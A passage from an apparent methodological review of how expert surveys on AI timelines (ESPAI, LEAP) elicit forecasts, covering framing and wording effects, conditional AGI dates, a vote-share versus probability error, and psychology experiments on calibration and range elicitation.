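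The gap between the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats is clearly a framing effect, because both use the same definition of HLMI. The gap between HLMI and FAOL is a framing effect only to the extent that respondents would accept, on reflection, that both questions describe the same event. If they understand the questions differently, they can give different answers without anyone making a mistake. "Wording effect" is therefore a safer name for this gap until respondents are asked whether the two questions mean the same thing.

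The distinction also affects whether to combine the two forecasts into one figure. Combining them could make sense if people have one vague belief and the wording changes how they report it, but if they are forecasting two different events, the combined figure is not a forecast of either event.

### A year with a condition attached

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put two questions about AGI to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions in repeated waves. The first was how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. The second was what year this will happen, if it does. The median answers were 80% and 2050.

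It would be easy to read 2050 as the year by which experts see an even chance of AGI. But a person who holds both views gives AGI only a 40% chance by 2050, because she sees a 50% chance of that date in the 80% of cases where it arrives before 2100 at all:

P(AGI by 2050) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The experts' other conditional answers, a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065, become 20% and 60% in the same way. Her unconditional median is the year at which the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That year falls between 2050 and 2065, and is about 2057 if she spreads her probability evenly over those years. The Institute's heading for this result mentions "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", and the condition appears only in the text below. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, also gave 80% and had a conditional median of 2047, so one person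 with their median views would give a 40% chance by 2047.

This calculation works for one person but not necessarily for the panel, because the median probability and the median year may come from different people. Suppose three panelists answer 95% and 2050, 80% and 2065, and 30% and 2040. The median answers, 80% and 2050, imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. But the panelists' individual answers imply chances of 47.5%, less than 40% and less than 30%, so the median chance is below 40%. An analyst should combine each person's two answers before taking the median.

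ESPAI's organisers tell respondents to assume no disruption, so the HLMI date is conditional as well. They never ask how likely a disruption is, so nobody can convert 2042 into an unconditional date from the survey alone.

The LEAP question uses the Institute's definition of AGI, which requires a commercial system that can beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts' dates are still much closer to ESPAI's date for HLMI than to its date for FAOL. Asking about occupations is evidently not enough on its own to push forecasts to the end of the century. Leaving out physical work may have brought the date forward, but so may the 90% allowance, the looser cost limit or the different group of respondents.

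### Forecasting how a panel will vote

The first LEAP wave, in summer 2025, included a question about three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. Panelists had to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. They did not have to say how likely each scenario was. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario, which the Institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

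Bouchard objected that a share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think the candidate is 70% or 90% likely to win, and we can't infer which from the 55%. Likewise, a panelist who expects 30% of her colleagues to choose a scenario should answer 30% whether she is barely confident in that estimate or almost certain of it.

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, the blogger titotal (2025) worked out how far a forecaster's probability of rapid progress can differ from her probability that the panel will pick "rapid". She might see a 23% chance of rapid progress, and think the panel has a 90% chance of picking "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. Her probability that the panel picks "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

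The best forecast of a vote share also depends on how the Institute scores it. Suppose she expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" after rapid progress and 20% otherwise. If the penalty is the square of her error, as titotal says it was, she should give the average of the two shares, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is, which is again about 36%. If the penalty is the size of the error, she should say 20%, the share in the more likely case. Few people will work this out in the middle of a long survey.

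Under the squared penalty, her best answer is the probability she assigns to a randomly picked panelist choosing "rapid" in 2030. This equals her probability of rapid progress if she expects the whole panel to agree and to be right.

In the discussion under Bouchard's post, one of the report's authors defended presenting the results as probabilities. The author explained that the question has no objective answer, so the Institute was relying on the panel's future judgement to settle it, which makes it possible to score and reward the forecasts. The author conceded that the report should have said "best matching", because reality may fit none of the scenarios well. According to titotal, Ezra Karger of the Institute also argued that a stubborn panelist who would call any outcome rapid can still give a useful forecast of what his colleagues will say.

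titotal accepts the need for questions that can be scored, but doubts that a single number can separate a panelist's view of AI from his view of the panel. An answer of 50% could come from someone who sees even odds of rapid progress and trusts the panel, or from someone who thinks the panel will answer at random.

By early December 2025 the Institute had corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to say that the rapid scenario is the closest match. A comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which announced the panel, notes the same change to the announcement. Karger maintained that the problem did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that the criticism concerned one question out of 18, though it was one of the few about AI progress in general.

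The new wording matches the question, but it can't change what respondents thought they were answering. The Institute's staff had described the item in three different ways, in the question, a footnote and the main text, so some panelists probably mixed them up too. At least one panelist, the superforecaster David Mathers, said in the forum discussion that he had misread the item.

Bouchard's original complaint was about the scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots load dishwashers in some homes. Anyone who expected less progress still had to predict votes for the three options, and the label "slow" may have suggested that this was the least progress to expect. The report's author answered that "best matching" covers outcomes below the slow scenario, and that some people thought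 the slow scenario had already come true. Neither side could show how much the choice of scenarios affected the answers, because the Institute had used only one version. The author said that LEAP was including tests of framing and would publish the results.

titotal recommends asking directly for the probability of each scenario, and then asking separately how the panel will vote. The 2026 AGI question goes part of the way. It asks for the probability that a majority of panelists will agree, which avoids the confusion between shares and chances. But a panelist who thinks AGI will arrive in 2045 and that her colleagues will argue about it for ten years should still answer 2055.

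## Laboratory experiments on why the two formats disagree

ESPAI's random assignment shows that the question format changes the forecasts, but not why. Psychologists have compared the same two formats on quantities with known answers, such as a country's population, tomorrow's temperature or the hours a programmer spends on a job. In most of these experiments, people who gave values for set probabilities produced probability curves that were too steep, while people who gave probabilities for set values produced flatter ones.

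The AI surveys show some of that flattening, but the number of years until the 50% date for HLMI also doubles between the two formats. The laboratory experiments do much less to explain a shift of that kind. AI Impacts says it has not seen the bias elsewhere.

### Populations, temperatures and probability wheels

David Seaver, Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards reported one of the first direct comparisons in 1975 and published it in 1978. They had 41 students each judge 20 unknown quantities. Two groups received probabilities from 1% to 99%, or the equivalent odds, and supplied values. Three groups received values and supplied probabilities or odds, judging, for example, how likely it was that Canada had more than 25 million people in 1973.

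| Students received | Students supplied | Truth inside the middle 50% | Truth outside the 1–99% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Values | 42% | 34% |
| Odds | Values | 53% | 24% |
| Values | Probabilities | 57% | 5% |
| Values | Odds | 47% | 5% |
| Values | Odds on a logarithmic scale | 31% | 20% |

Perfect calibration would give 50% and 2%. The groups in the first and third rows differ most in the tails, where the true value fell about seven times as often for one group as for the other. But the students in the last row also received values and did almost as badly as those in the second row, so the scale on which people answer matters too. Each group had only seven to nine members.

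This result may also not carry over to AI surveys. If the experimenters chose values near the truth, a student who read "25 million" learnt roughly how large the answer was. The organisers of an AI survey don't know when HLMI will arrive, so their 10, 20 and 40 years can't help respondents in this way, though they can still mislead them.

Other early comparisons gave conflicting results. Pitz (1974) had 44 college students use both formats and found worse calibration when they supplied values than when they supplied probabilities. Murphy and Winkler found the reverse among professional weather forecasters predicting the next day's high temperature. The five who supplied temperatures for given probabilities were better calibrated than the four who supplied probabilities for given ranges. People can also be poorly calibrated when the values are fixed. Staël von Holstein gave 28 people fixed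 ranges of temperature and rainfall, and the truth fell in the outermost 2% of their distributions about 30% of the time.

Abbas and colleagues reported a later experiment in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (2008). In one method, participants saw a probability wheel, a disc with a coloured sector of a given size, and looked for the value at which a bet on the unknown quantity and a bet on the wheel seemed equally good. In the other method, the value was fixed and participants judged its probability. Fixed values had a "slight but consistent" advantage in accuracy and in the precision of the estimated percentiles. With fixed values, answers also less often broke the rule that a cumulative curve never goes down, and most participants preferred this method. The advantage is much smaller than the one in the 1975 table.

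Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman designed the experiment that comes closest to the comparison in ESPAI. One group gave either the 10th or the 90th percentile for each of 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. A second group then saw the first group's median answers and gave the odds that the true value was above each 10th percentile or below each 90th. If both groups held the same beliefs, the second should have given odds of 9 to 1 (90%), but its median answer was 3 to 1 (75%). Compared with the true values, the first group's distributions were too narrow and the second group's were too flat.

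Tversky and Kahneman explained both errors by anchoring, the tendency to start from some number and adjust too little. People asked for a value start from their best guess and set their outer percentiles too close to it, while people asked for a probability start from even odds and answer too close to 50%. They added that a suitable combination of the two formats might be well calibrated. This is the best argument for ESPAI's practice of averaging them, but it applies only to errors in the width of the curve. If one format also misplaces the median, averaging removes only part of that error.

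### How long a software job will take

Estimating a software project is more like forecasting AI timelines than estimating a population is, because it also involves predicting a duration. In *Uncertainty Intervals Versus Interval Uncertainty*, Jørgensen and Teigen (2002) compared two ways of asking developers how uncertain their effort estimates were. Jørgensen gives the details in a later paper, *Realism in Assessment of Effort Estimation Uncertainty* (2004).

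The experimenters paid 29 developers and project managers from a Norwegian company to estimate 30 programming tasks that another company had already completed. After estimating the most likely effort, half gave a minimum and a maximum that would include the actual effort with 90% probability. The other half gave the probability that the actual effort would be between 50% and 200% of their estimate. Everyone first trained on ten projects, and learnt the actual effort after each estimate.

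| Tasks | Own range: stated confidence | Own range: actual hits | Given range: stated confidence | Given range: actual hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | 64% | 73% | 67% |
| 11–20 | 90% | 70% | 71% | 69% |
| 21–30 | 90% | 81% | 71% | 73% |

People who set their own ranges improved with feedback but were still overconfident at the end. Those who judged a given range were close to accurate throughout. The range came from a NASA handbook rather than from someone who knew the answers, so this experiment avoids the weakness of the question about Canada.

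Jørgensen then tried the two questions on 70 real projects in two companies, where a manager at each assigned the question at random. For 47 projects the estimators set their own 90% ranges, which contained the actual effort 74% of the time. For the other 23 they estimated the probability that the effort would exceed half the estimate and the probability that it would stay below twice the estimate. Their average confidence was 88%, and the reported hit rate was 87%.

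That match shows good calibration only if the 87% counts each side of the range separately, in which case six of the 23 projects fell outside the range. Two one-sided confidences of 88% leave 12% on each side, so they imply only 76% confidence in the whole range. If the 87% counts whole ranges, the estimators were therefore underconfident by about 11 points. They were not overconfident in either case, even though their estimates missed by more on average (36% against 22%), which suggests that they had the harder projects.

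One explanation Jørgensen offers is that giving people a range suits the way they remember past projects. A manager who recalls that one project in ten overran by more than half can directly estimate a 10% chance that the next one will. To give a maximum with 90% confidence, he would have to rank past projects by their overrun and find the right one. Forecasters of HLMI don't have this advantage, because there are no earlier arrivals of human-level AI to count.

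Another explanation is that people give narrow ranges to avoid looking incompetent. One developer told the researchers that a very wide range would suggest a total lack of competence. Managers rated developers with narrow ranges as more skilled, even after learning that those ranges were strongly overconfident. AI researchers answering a survey have less reason to worry about a boss, but they may still be embarrassed to answer "5 to 300 years".

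Both explanations are about the width of a range, and Jørgensen warns that the benefit might shrink or disappear at lower confidence levels. His results are therefore more relevant to the 90% date for HLMI than to the 50% date.

### Inverted questions and calendar dates

Halkjelsvik, Jørgensen and Teigen (2011) also swapped the given quantity and the requested one, but without asking for probabilities. They compared "how long will this take?" with "how much can you do in this time?". In the example in their paper's title, a person needs five minutes to read two pages but expects to read four pages in five minutes, so reversing the question doubles the implied reading speed.

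A plausible reason is that people adjust too little to the quantity they are given. They then overestimate how long a small job takes and how much work can be done in a short time. Forecasting AI is very different from estimating reading speed, but if the same bias applies, people's estimates of the wait for a milestone would be too close to some familiar length. In the fixed-probabilities format, they would therefore predict distant milestones too early, and the error would be larger for milestones that are further away.

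The 2023 survey found the opposite order, with the formats disagreeing proportionally less about the 10% date for FAOL than about the much earlier 10% date for HLMI. Squeezing might still contribute, but it doesn't explain this difference.

Daniel Read and colleagues (2005) found that wording also affects how much people discount a future reward, that is, how much less they value it because they must wait. People discounted less when the timing was given as a calendar date than when it was given as the equivalent delay, such as six months. One interpretation of this date/delay effect is that a date draws less attention to the length of the wait.

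This effect can't explain the gap within ESPAI, because both halves of the respondents work with years from now. It could distort comparisons between surveys, because Müller and Bostrom had people choose calendar years, while ESPAI has them count years from now. If "2046" feels nearer than "20 years from now", people should give a lower probability for 2046 and name later dates when they answer in calendar years. However, Read and colleagues studied how people value rewards, and forecasts of dates may not behave the same way.

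### The explanations applied to HLMI

The raw medians for HLMI allow a rough numerical test of the proposed biases. The smooth curve for Ana, whose dates match the medians of the fixed-probabilities half, reaches 23%, 50% and 82% after 10, 20 and 40 years. Each bias changes these three numbers differently, and the table compares the results with the median answers from the fixed-years half.

| Assumption | Chance by year 10 | Chance by year 20 | Chance by year 40 |
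|---|---|---|---|
| No bias in either format | 23% | 50% | 82% |
| Probabilities drawn towards 50% | 35% | 50% | 68% |
| Probabilities drawn all the way to an even split over the periods | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Dates read off four imagined outcomes | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Dates given without a 20% chance of "never" | 18% | 40% | 66% |
| Median answers in the fixed-years half | 10% | 30% | 50% |

These illustrations use a single curve, and it is not known how strong any of the biases is in AI forecasts, so the directions are more informative than the exact figures.

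The second row uses a pull towards 50% as strong as the one Tversky and Kahneman observed. Their second group turned odds of 9 to 1 into 3 to 1, the square root, and the same rule turns 23% into 35% and 82% into 68%. The pull raises the probability for near dates, but the fixed-years half gave a lower one. It also leaves an answer of 50% unchanged, so it cannot turn 50% at year 20 into 30%. Only the answer for year 40 moves in the right direction, so the pull towards 50% fails as a general explanation of the gap.

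Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) found a different bias, in which people spreading probability over several options start near an equal share for each and adjust too little. Their answers therefore depend on how the experimenter divides up the possibilities, which psychologists call partition dependence. Fan, in *Estimating Subjective Probabilities of Bounded Continuous Distributions*, lists it among the weaknesses of existing methods for eliciting such distributions.

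The years 10, 20 and 40 divide the future into four periods, including the one after year 40. Splitting the probability equally among these periods would give a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of HLMI by those years, which is almost what Ana already believes, so a pull towards an even split would hardly change the HLMI forecast. The forecast would also hardly change if respondents took the middle year on the form as a hint about the likely date, because year 20 is also the median date in the other half.

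For FAOL, this kind of pull works in the wrong direction. Every year on the form comes before the 50% date given by the other half of respondents, so a pull toward equal shares would raise the probabilities, but the median answers were very low.

### A few imagined outcomes

The naive sampling model of Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Patrik Hansson (2007) explains the laboratory results without appealing to anchoring. In this model, people bring a few similar cases to mind and assume that these have the same spread as the whole population. This assumption causes errors even when the cases are representative, because the sample is small.

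If someone thinks of n cases drawn at random from the true distribution, the range from the smallest to the largest contains, on average, a share (n − 1)/(n + 1) of that distribution. With four cases the share is 60%, so a person who reports the extremes as her 10% and 90% points gives a range that is too narrow, because those points should enclose 80%. If she judges the probability of falling below a given value instead, she can use the proportion of the same four cases that fall below it, which is correct on average.

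Researchers have no past arrivals of HLMI to remember, so applying the model to AI means assuming that they imagine a few possible futures and treat them like remembered cases. Ana's dates of 5 and 50 years would then be the 20% and 80% points of her real beliefs. Drawing straight lines between her three points gives the 30%, 50% and 70% in the table.

The model predicts a steeper curve in the fixed-probabilities half and no systematic shift in the middle. That resembles the 2016 forecasts for Atari games but not those for HLMI, where the 50% dates differ most. The model's prediction for the 10% date also fails. People who read dates off a small sample should put that date too late, but in the AI surveys the fixed-probabilities half put it earlier than the other half did.

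Imagining only a few outcomes can also push a survey's median below its average. Suppose the true chance of an event by some year is 10%, and each respondent imagines four outcomes and reports the share in which the event has happened by then. About 66% of respondents will imagine no outcome in which it has happened (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66) and will answer 0%, so the median is zero even though the average is still 10%. This could explain some of the very low medians for FAOL, though respondents' actual answers are more fine-grained than 0%, 25% and 50%.

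### A date question takes the event for granted

The question "How many years until you expect a 90% probability" is easiest to answer for someone who assumes that the event will happen. Someone asked for a probability can express doubt by giving a low number. If people ignore the chance that HLMI never arrives when they name dates, their dates describe only the futures in which it arrives.

The size of this effect can be calculated with the same multiplication as for LEAP's conditional AGI dates. If Ana's dates leave out a 20% chance of "never", her 23%, 50% and 82% become 18%, 40% and 66%. With a 40% chance of "never", they become 14%, 30% and 49%, close to the medians of the fixed-years half. This is the only bias in the table that lowers all three numbers.

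It seems unlikely that the typical respondent gave "never" a 40% chance, though that would explain why the two formats disagree. Anyone who gave "never" more than a 10% chance should have ticked it for the 90% date, but only 16.5% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents did. The share could be larger for ESPAI's harder milestone, but it would have to be much larger for this explanation to work.

The forecasts for retail salespeople are a further problem. Adamczewski reports that more than a quarter of the respondents asked about fixed years gave a 100% chance by 2073, which leaves no room for "never". The formats still disagreed widely about 2043. A date question might also lead people to imagine how a milestone is reached and forget about delays as well as outright failure. This broader explanation could account for more of the gap, but it makes no precise prediction and can't account for the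 2019 milestones on which fixed years gave the earlier forecasts.

Rounding seems too weak to explain much of the disagreement. People like to answer 5, 10, 20 or 50 years, and someone who believes 24 may well write 20. But 30 and 40 are round numbers too, so someone whose 50% date is 40 years away has no need to write 20. Respondents also round percentages, and one who thinks the chance of FAOL within ten years is 1% may write 0%, which makes the forecast look slightly later. Rounding can distort the comparison of medians by a few percentage points or a few years, but it can't double the number of years people forecast.

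### Where the years on the form do fit the evidence

The even split predicts answers about nearer milestones much better. For retail salespeople, equal shares would give a 50% probability by 2043, the middle year on the form. The median answer was exactly 50%, even though the dates given by the other half of respondents implied a much higher probability. The pull towards 50% would also lower the answer.

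Forecasts for the high-grade history essay help distinguish the equal-shares explanation from a pull towards 50%. Ten years was the nearest horizon on the 2016 form and the furthest on the 2019 one, so people who split probability equally among the intervals would have given it 25% in 2016 and 75% in 2019. The median answers were 25% and 85%. The people who supplied dates in 2019 put the 50% point at ten years, and a pull towards 50% can't raise a probability from 50% to 85%.

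The ten-year probability also rose between the surveys for laundry, the Putnam contest and Python. Real changes of opinion may explain part of the rise, especially for the Putnam contest, where the supplied dates also moved much closer. For laundry, the supplied date moved further away even though the probability rose, which a change of opinion can't easily explain.

Anchoring on the numbers themselves would have a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune before people estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. If an obviously random number can shift estimates, years that the survey's organisers chose could well do so too. A form that mentions 50 years may make people think in longer periods than one that stops at 10.

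No single explanation fits all the forecasts. The years on the form are a credible cause of the gap for near milestones. For HLMI, the best candidate is a date question that hides respondents' doubt, although it probably explains less than half of the gap. The naive sampling model may account for some of the flattening at high probabilities.

### Experiments that would decide between them

The most useful change to ESPAI would be to randomise the years. One third of the fixed-years half could see 5, 10 and 20 years, another third 10, 20 and 40, and the rest 20, 40 and 80. All three groups would give a probability for year 20, and random assignment would make their beliefs about it the same on average. If the choice of years has no influence, their average answers for year 20 should match. If respondents instead split the probability evenly among the four periods before, between and after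 the years shown, the answers would be 75%, 50% and 25% respectively.

If the survey had as many respondents as in 2023, each form would get about 280 answers. Adamczewski gives 4% and 75% as the 15th and 85th percentiles for year 20, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 34 points. The standard error of the difference between two forms would be about 3 points. Even a pull at a fifth of its full strength would separate the first and last forms by 10 points, which is enough to detect.

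A fourth form could repeat Tversky and Kahneman's comparison for AI by asking for the probability of HLMI within 5, 20 and 50 years, the median dates from the fixed-probabilities half. If the format had no effect, respondents with the same beliefs as that half should give medians of 10%, 50% and 90%, and analysts wouldn't need to guess the shape of the curve between the points. A pull towards 50% would raise the 5-year median above 10% and lower the 50-year median below 90%. If doubt about whether HLMI will ever arrive causes the gap, all three medians should be lower than expected.

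The organisers could test that doubt by asking a random half of the respondents in each format for the probability that HLMI will ever exist, before asking about dates. Respondents who are asked for dates should then give later ones or leave the 90% box empty, and the gap between the formats should shrink. If the gap stays the same, the explanation is probably wrong.

To find out which format distorts people's beliefs more, researchers need to control what participants see, so that every question has a correct answer. Daniel Goldstein and David Rothschild did this in *Lay understanding of probability distributions* (2014) and found that participants' accuracy depended strongly on how they had to report the distribution.

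The same method would work for waiting times. Participants could look through the records of 100 projects, of which 80 finished after various lengths of time and 20 were abandoned. Half of the participants would give the time by which a similar new project has a 50% chance of being finished, and the other half would give the chance that it is finished by certain times. The correct 50% time is when 50 of the 100 projects had finished. People who forget the abandoned projects would give the time when 40 had finished, which is half of the 80.

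## Experiments on whether a 10–90 range is wide enough

A researcher's single 10–90 range for HLMI can't show whether she is well calibrated, because even a well-calibrated forecaster should miss one time in five. Psychologists therefore ask people for ranges on many questions and compute the hit rate, the share of ranges that contain the right answer. Someone whose 10–90 ranges have a hit rate well below 80% is overconfident.

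A handful of questions is too few to show whether someone's ranges are wide enough. A perfectly calibrated person who gives ten 80% ranges will still miss four or more times in about 12% of cases. Asking more people the same questions doesn't solve this, because one surprising answer can fall outside everyone's range. In *Better Sure than Safe?*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken asked 20 software professionals to estimate a project that had actually taken about 2,400 hours, and only two of their 90% ranges included that figure. But all 18 misses came from the same overrun, so they are much weaker evidence than 18 misses on different projects would be.

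The width of the ranges also matters. A forecast that HLMI will arrive in "between 1 and 1,000 years" may well be right, but it is too wide to be useful. If two forecasters have the same hit rate, the one with the narrower ranges is more useful.

### Hit rates in experiments

In *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (1982), Alpert and Raiffa asked people to estimate percentiles for unknown quantities. Half of the true values should have fallen between the 25th and 75th percentiles, but only about 33% did, according to a passage quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025). *Overconfidence in Estimation* (1991) notes that the experimenters had explained in detail how to assess the distributions, so lack of instruction is probably not the reason. Alpert and Raiffa doubted that telling everyone to spread out their answers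 would be enough, because the error varied a lot between questions and between people.

Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman (2004) compared two ways of asking for an 80% range. When people gave both ends in answer to one question, the range contained the truth 39% of the time. When they answered two separate questions, giving one value they were 90% sure was too low and another they were 90% sure was too high, the range contained the truth 57% of the time. Soll and Klayman suggest that two questions make people search their memory twice and find more varied evidence.

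In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv found that experts were about as overconfident as novices. They asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, about both the industry and the university. The experts' ranges had midpoints closer to the truth but were also narrower, and the two effects cancelled out.

People also seem to pay little attention to the confidence level in the question. Jørgensen and colleagues asked 105 computer science students to estimate the hours they would need for a programming task. Each student gave a minimum and a maximum for one of four confidence levels. The table shows the width of the range divided by the student's most likely estimate. The last column shows how wide the ranges should have been if the 50% group was right and the possible outcomes followed a normal distribution.

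| Confidence requested | Students | Median relative width | Width implied by the 50% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 26 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 24 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 27 | 0.7 | 3.1 |

The students never carried out the task, so this experiment gives no hit rates. *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain* (Teigen and Jørgensen, 2005) reports five experiments on general knowledge, in which the width of the ranges also hardly changed with the confidence level. When people were asked how confident they were in their 90% ranges, the answer could be 50% or less, and the hit rates were lower still.

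If people give much the same range whatever confidence level they are asked for, they should be most overconfident at high levels and could be underconfident at low ones. David Budescu and Ning Du (2007) found this pattern: 90% ranges were too narrow, 70% ranges were about right and 50% ranges were too wide. But Alpert and Raiffa's 50% ranges were much too narrow, so no single level gives ranges of the right width for every kind of question.

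### What this means for the 10% and 90% dates

The 10/50/90 question asks for each date separately, as the better of Soll and Klayman's two versions did. It also asks for an 80% range, which is less demanding than the 90% ranges in most of these experiments. Jørgensen and colleagues say that most developers would probably give a wider range for 99% than for 50% if asked for both. The 10/50/90 question asks each respondent for only one range, so respondents can't make that comparison. Also asking for the 25% and 75% dates would give them a second range to compare.

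Even so, the outer dates could easily be too close together. Suppose Ana, the invented forecaster who answered 5, 20 and 50 years, is as overconfident as the people in Soll and Klayman's better condition, so that ranges like hers contain the truth only 57% of the time. If her median is right and each half of her curve has the shape of a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale of years, each end of her range should be about 1.6 times as far from the median on that scale. A true 80% range would then run from about 2 to 89 years, and a government that plans for the 10% case would have about two years to prepare instead of five.

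This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the hit rate of 80% ranges for dates like that of HLMI. Facts that people have half forgotten may be a poor guide to events that haven't happened. Jørgensen's study of real software projects, where 90% ranges had a hit rate of 74%, suggests a milder problem. But Jørgensen and colleagues also looked at 49 activities within three industrial projects. The actual effort was supposed to be very unlikely to fall outside the range, yet the hit rates were 33%, 44% and 21%. One of these projects would have needed ranges almost nine times as wide to include about 90% of the outcomes.

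### Reordering and rewording the questions

The easiest remedy is to ask for the outer values before the median, which takes respondents no extra time, but there is little reason to expect it to help much. If anchoring on a best guess narrows the ranges, people should do better when they haven't yet written one down. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) reports three experiments, with 550 participants in total, in which some people gave their best judgment before constructing a range and others gave it afterwards. The order made no difference to the calibration of the ranges, perhaps because people may form a best guess in their heads before they are asked for it.

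Changing what the question asks for looks more promising. Teigen and Jørgensen found that people gave wider ranges when asked to name "improbable" upper and lower values, or to answer separate "more than" and "less than" questions. The 90% question for HLMI could likewise ask for the year by which it would be improbable (a 10% chance) that HLMI still didn't exist. Since this would replace an existing question, the survey should take about as long to answer.

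Another method is to have people think of reasons for an extreme outcome before they answer. A researcher might explain how HLMI could arrive within three years, then how the field could still lack it in 2100, before giving her dates. The best-known evidence comes from Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff (1980), whose participants chose between two answers to a question. People who first considered evidence against their choice reported less confidence in it. Choosing between two answers is simpler than giving a range, so it is uncertain how much the method would improve date forecasts. Writing even two short reasons would probably take a few minutes, longer than answering the date question itself.

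### The four-step question

Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, let experts choose their own confidence level. Each expert gives a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, then says how confident she is that the truth lies between the limits. The method includes the last step because people are better calibrated when they only have to judge how likely a range is.

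The researchers tested the method on 79 experts across three studies of disease rates and populations of marine invertebrates. Across the three studies combined, the experts' 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time, which is overconfidence of about 12 points (95% interval 3.5 to 20.3). Two of the studies also compared the method with the three-step version, in which the organisers set the confidence level. The method's estimated advantage was of medium size (0.61 standard deviations), but the 95% interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true advantage could be negligible. The method adds one short question per quantity.

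An analyst who wants an 80% range must then convert ranges given at other confidence levels. A common rule stretches each side in proportion. If Ana's limits are 5 and 50 years, her best guess is 20 and her confidence is 60%, the rule multiplies each limit's distance from 20 by 80/60. The upper limit moves to 60 years and the lower limit to zero, which would mean that HLMI might exist today. If her confidence were 50%, the lower limit would be four years ago. Stretching on a logarithmic scale keeps the lower limit above zero, and at 60% confidence it gives a range of about 3 to 68 years. With the four-step question, the dates for HLMI would therefore depend on one more choice by the analyst.

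A computer can avoid the conversion by adjusting the range while the person answers. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) reports that overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged the probability of ranges instead of producing them. Anders Winman, Patrik Hansson and Peter Juslin built a procedure on this finding. The program shows a range, and the person judges its probability. If the target is 80%, for example, the program shows a wider range after a lower answer and a narrower one after a higher answer, until the answer matches the target. This takes several judgments for each range. People who went back to giving ranges directly became as overconfident as before, so they hadn't learnt a better way to think about uncertainty.

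*More-Or-Less Elicitation* describes a related tool that also asks people for many small choices instead of a single answer, then works out a range consistent with those choices. In four experiments comparing it with eight methods of direct estimation, the tool greatly reduced overconfidence and produced more accurate best guesses.

### Probability for every interval

The Subjective Probability Interval Estimates (SPIES) method divides all possible outcomes into intervals and asks the respondent to give each one a probability, with a total of 100%. A program then starts from the most likely interval and adds neighbouring ones until the range contains 90% of the probability. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) compared these ranges with ones that people gave directly.

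| Quantity | Participants | Hit rate of direct 90% ranges | Hit rate of 90% ranges from SPIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington a month ahead | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years when US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

The two temperature experiments each depend on the weather over a few days. The actual highs were all between 67°F and 73°F in Pittsburgh and between 31°F and 40°F in Washington, so the participants were in effect answering the same one or two questions. The experiment on presidents is more convincing because it covered 16 elections spread over a century. Its SPIES ranges were 36 years wide on average, compared with 18 for the direct ranges.

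The Pittsburgh experiment also included separate questions for the 5th and 95th percentiles. The resulting ranges had a hit rate of 74%, the same as ranges given at once, so the advantage Soll and Klayman found for separate questions didn't appear.

Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, doubt that SPIES makes people less confident. Someone who sees eight or ten intervals may feel obliged to put a few per cent in each, even ones she considers impossible, which widens the calculated range without changing her beliefs. They therefore measured confidence in the same way for everyone. In one study, American football fans predicted a team's score. Some then filled in a distribution, others gave a 90% range, and the rest did neither. All rated how likely their prediction was to be within five points of the actual score, and chose whether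 to bet on it.

In ten preregistered studies by Hu and Simmons, giving a distribution usually made people more confident and sometimes had no effect. They think distributing the probabilities reinforces what people already believe. The effect didn't depend on whether people gave the distribution before or after their best guess. In three of the studies, interventions meant to lower confidence either had no effect or backfired. Haran and colleagues had found that people gave wider ordinary ranges after practising with SPIES, but Hu and Simmons couldn't replicate this.

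The two sets of results are compatible, because a form can produce better-calibrated ranges without making people feel less certain. For a survey of AI dates, the ranges matter more than the feelings. A narrow range may be weak evidence that someone is sure, however. In the football study, the width of people's direct 90% ranges had almost no correlation with their willingness to bet on their prediction (−0.05), while their confidence ratings had some (0.28).

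SPIES would let AI researchers put probability on "after 2100" and on "never", which the three boxes for years don't allow. However, the organisers would have to choose the intervals. In the Washington experiment, people who saw twice as many intervals, each smaller, put probability on more of them, but not enough to make up for the smaller size, so their ranges were narrower. Haran and colleagues call the method too complex and time-consuming for many everyday estimates, though they don't say how many minutes it adds. With ten intervals, a respondent must give ten numbers that add up to 100, instead of three years.

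### Interviews and test questions

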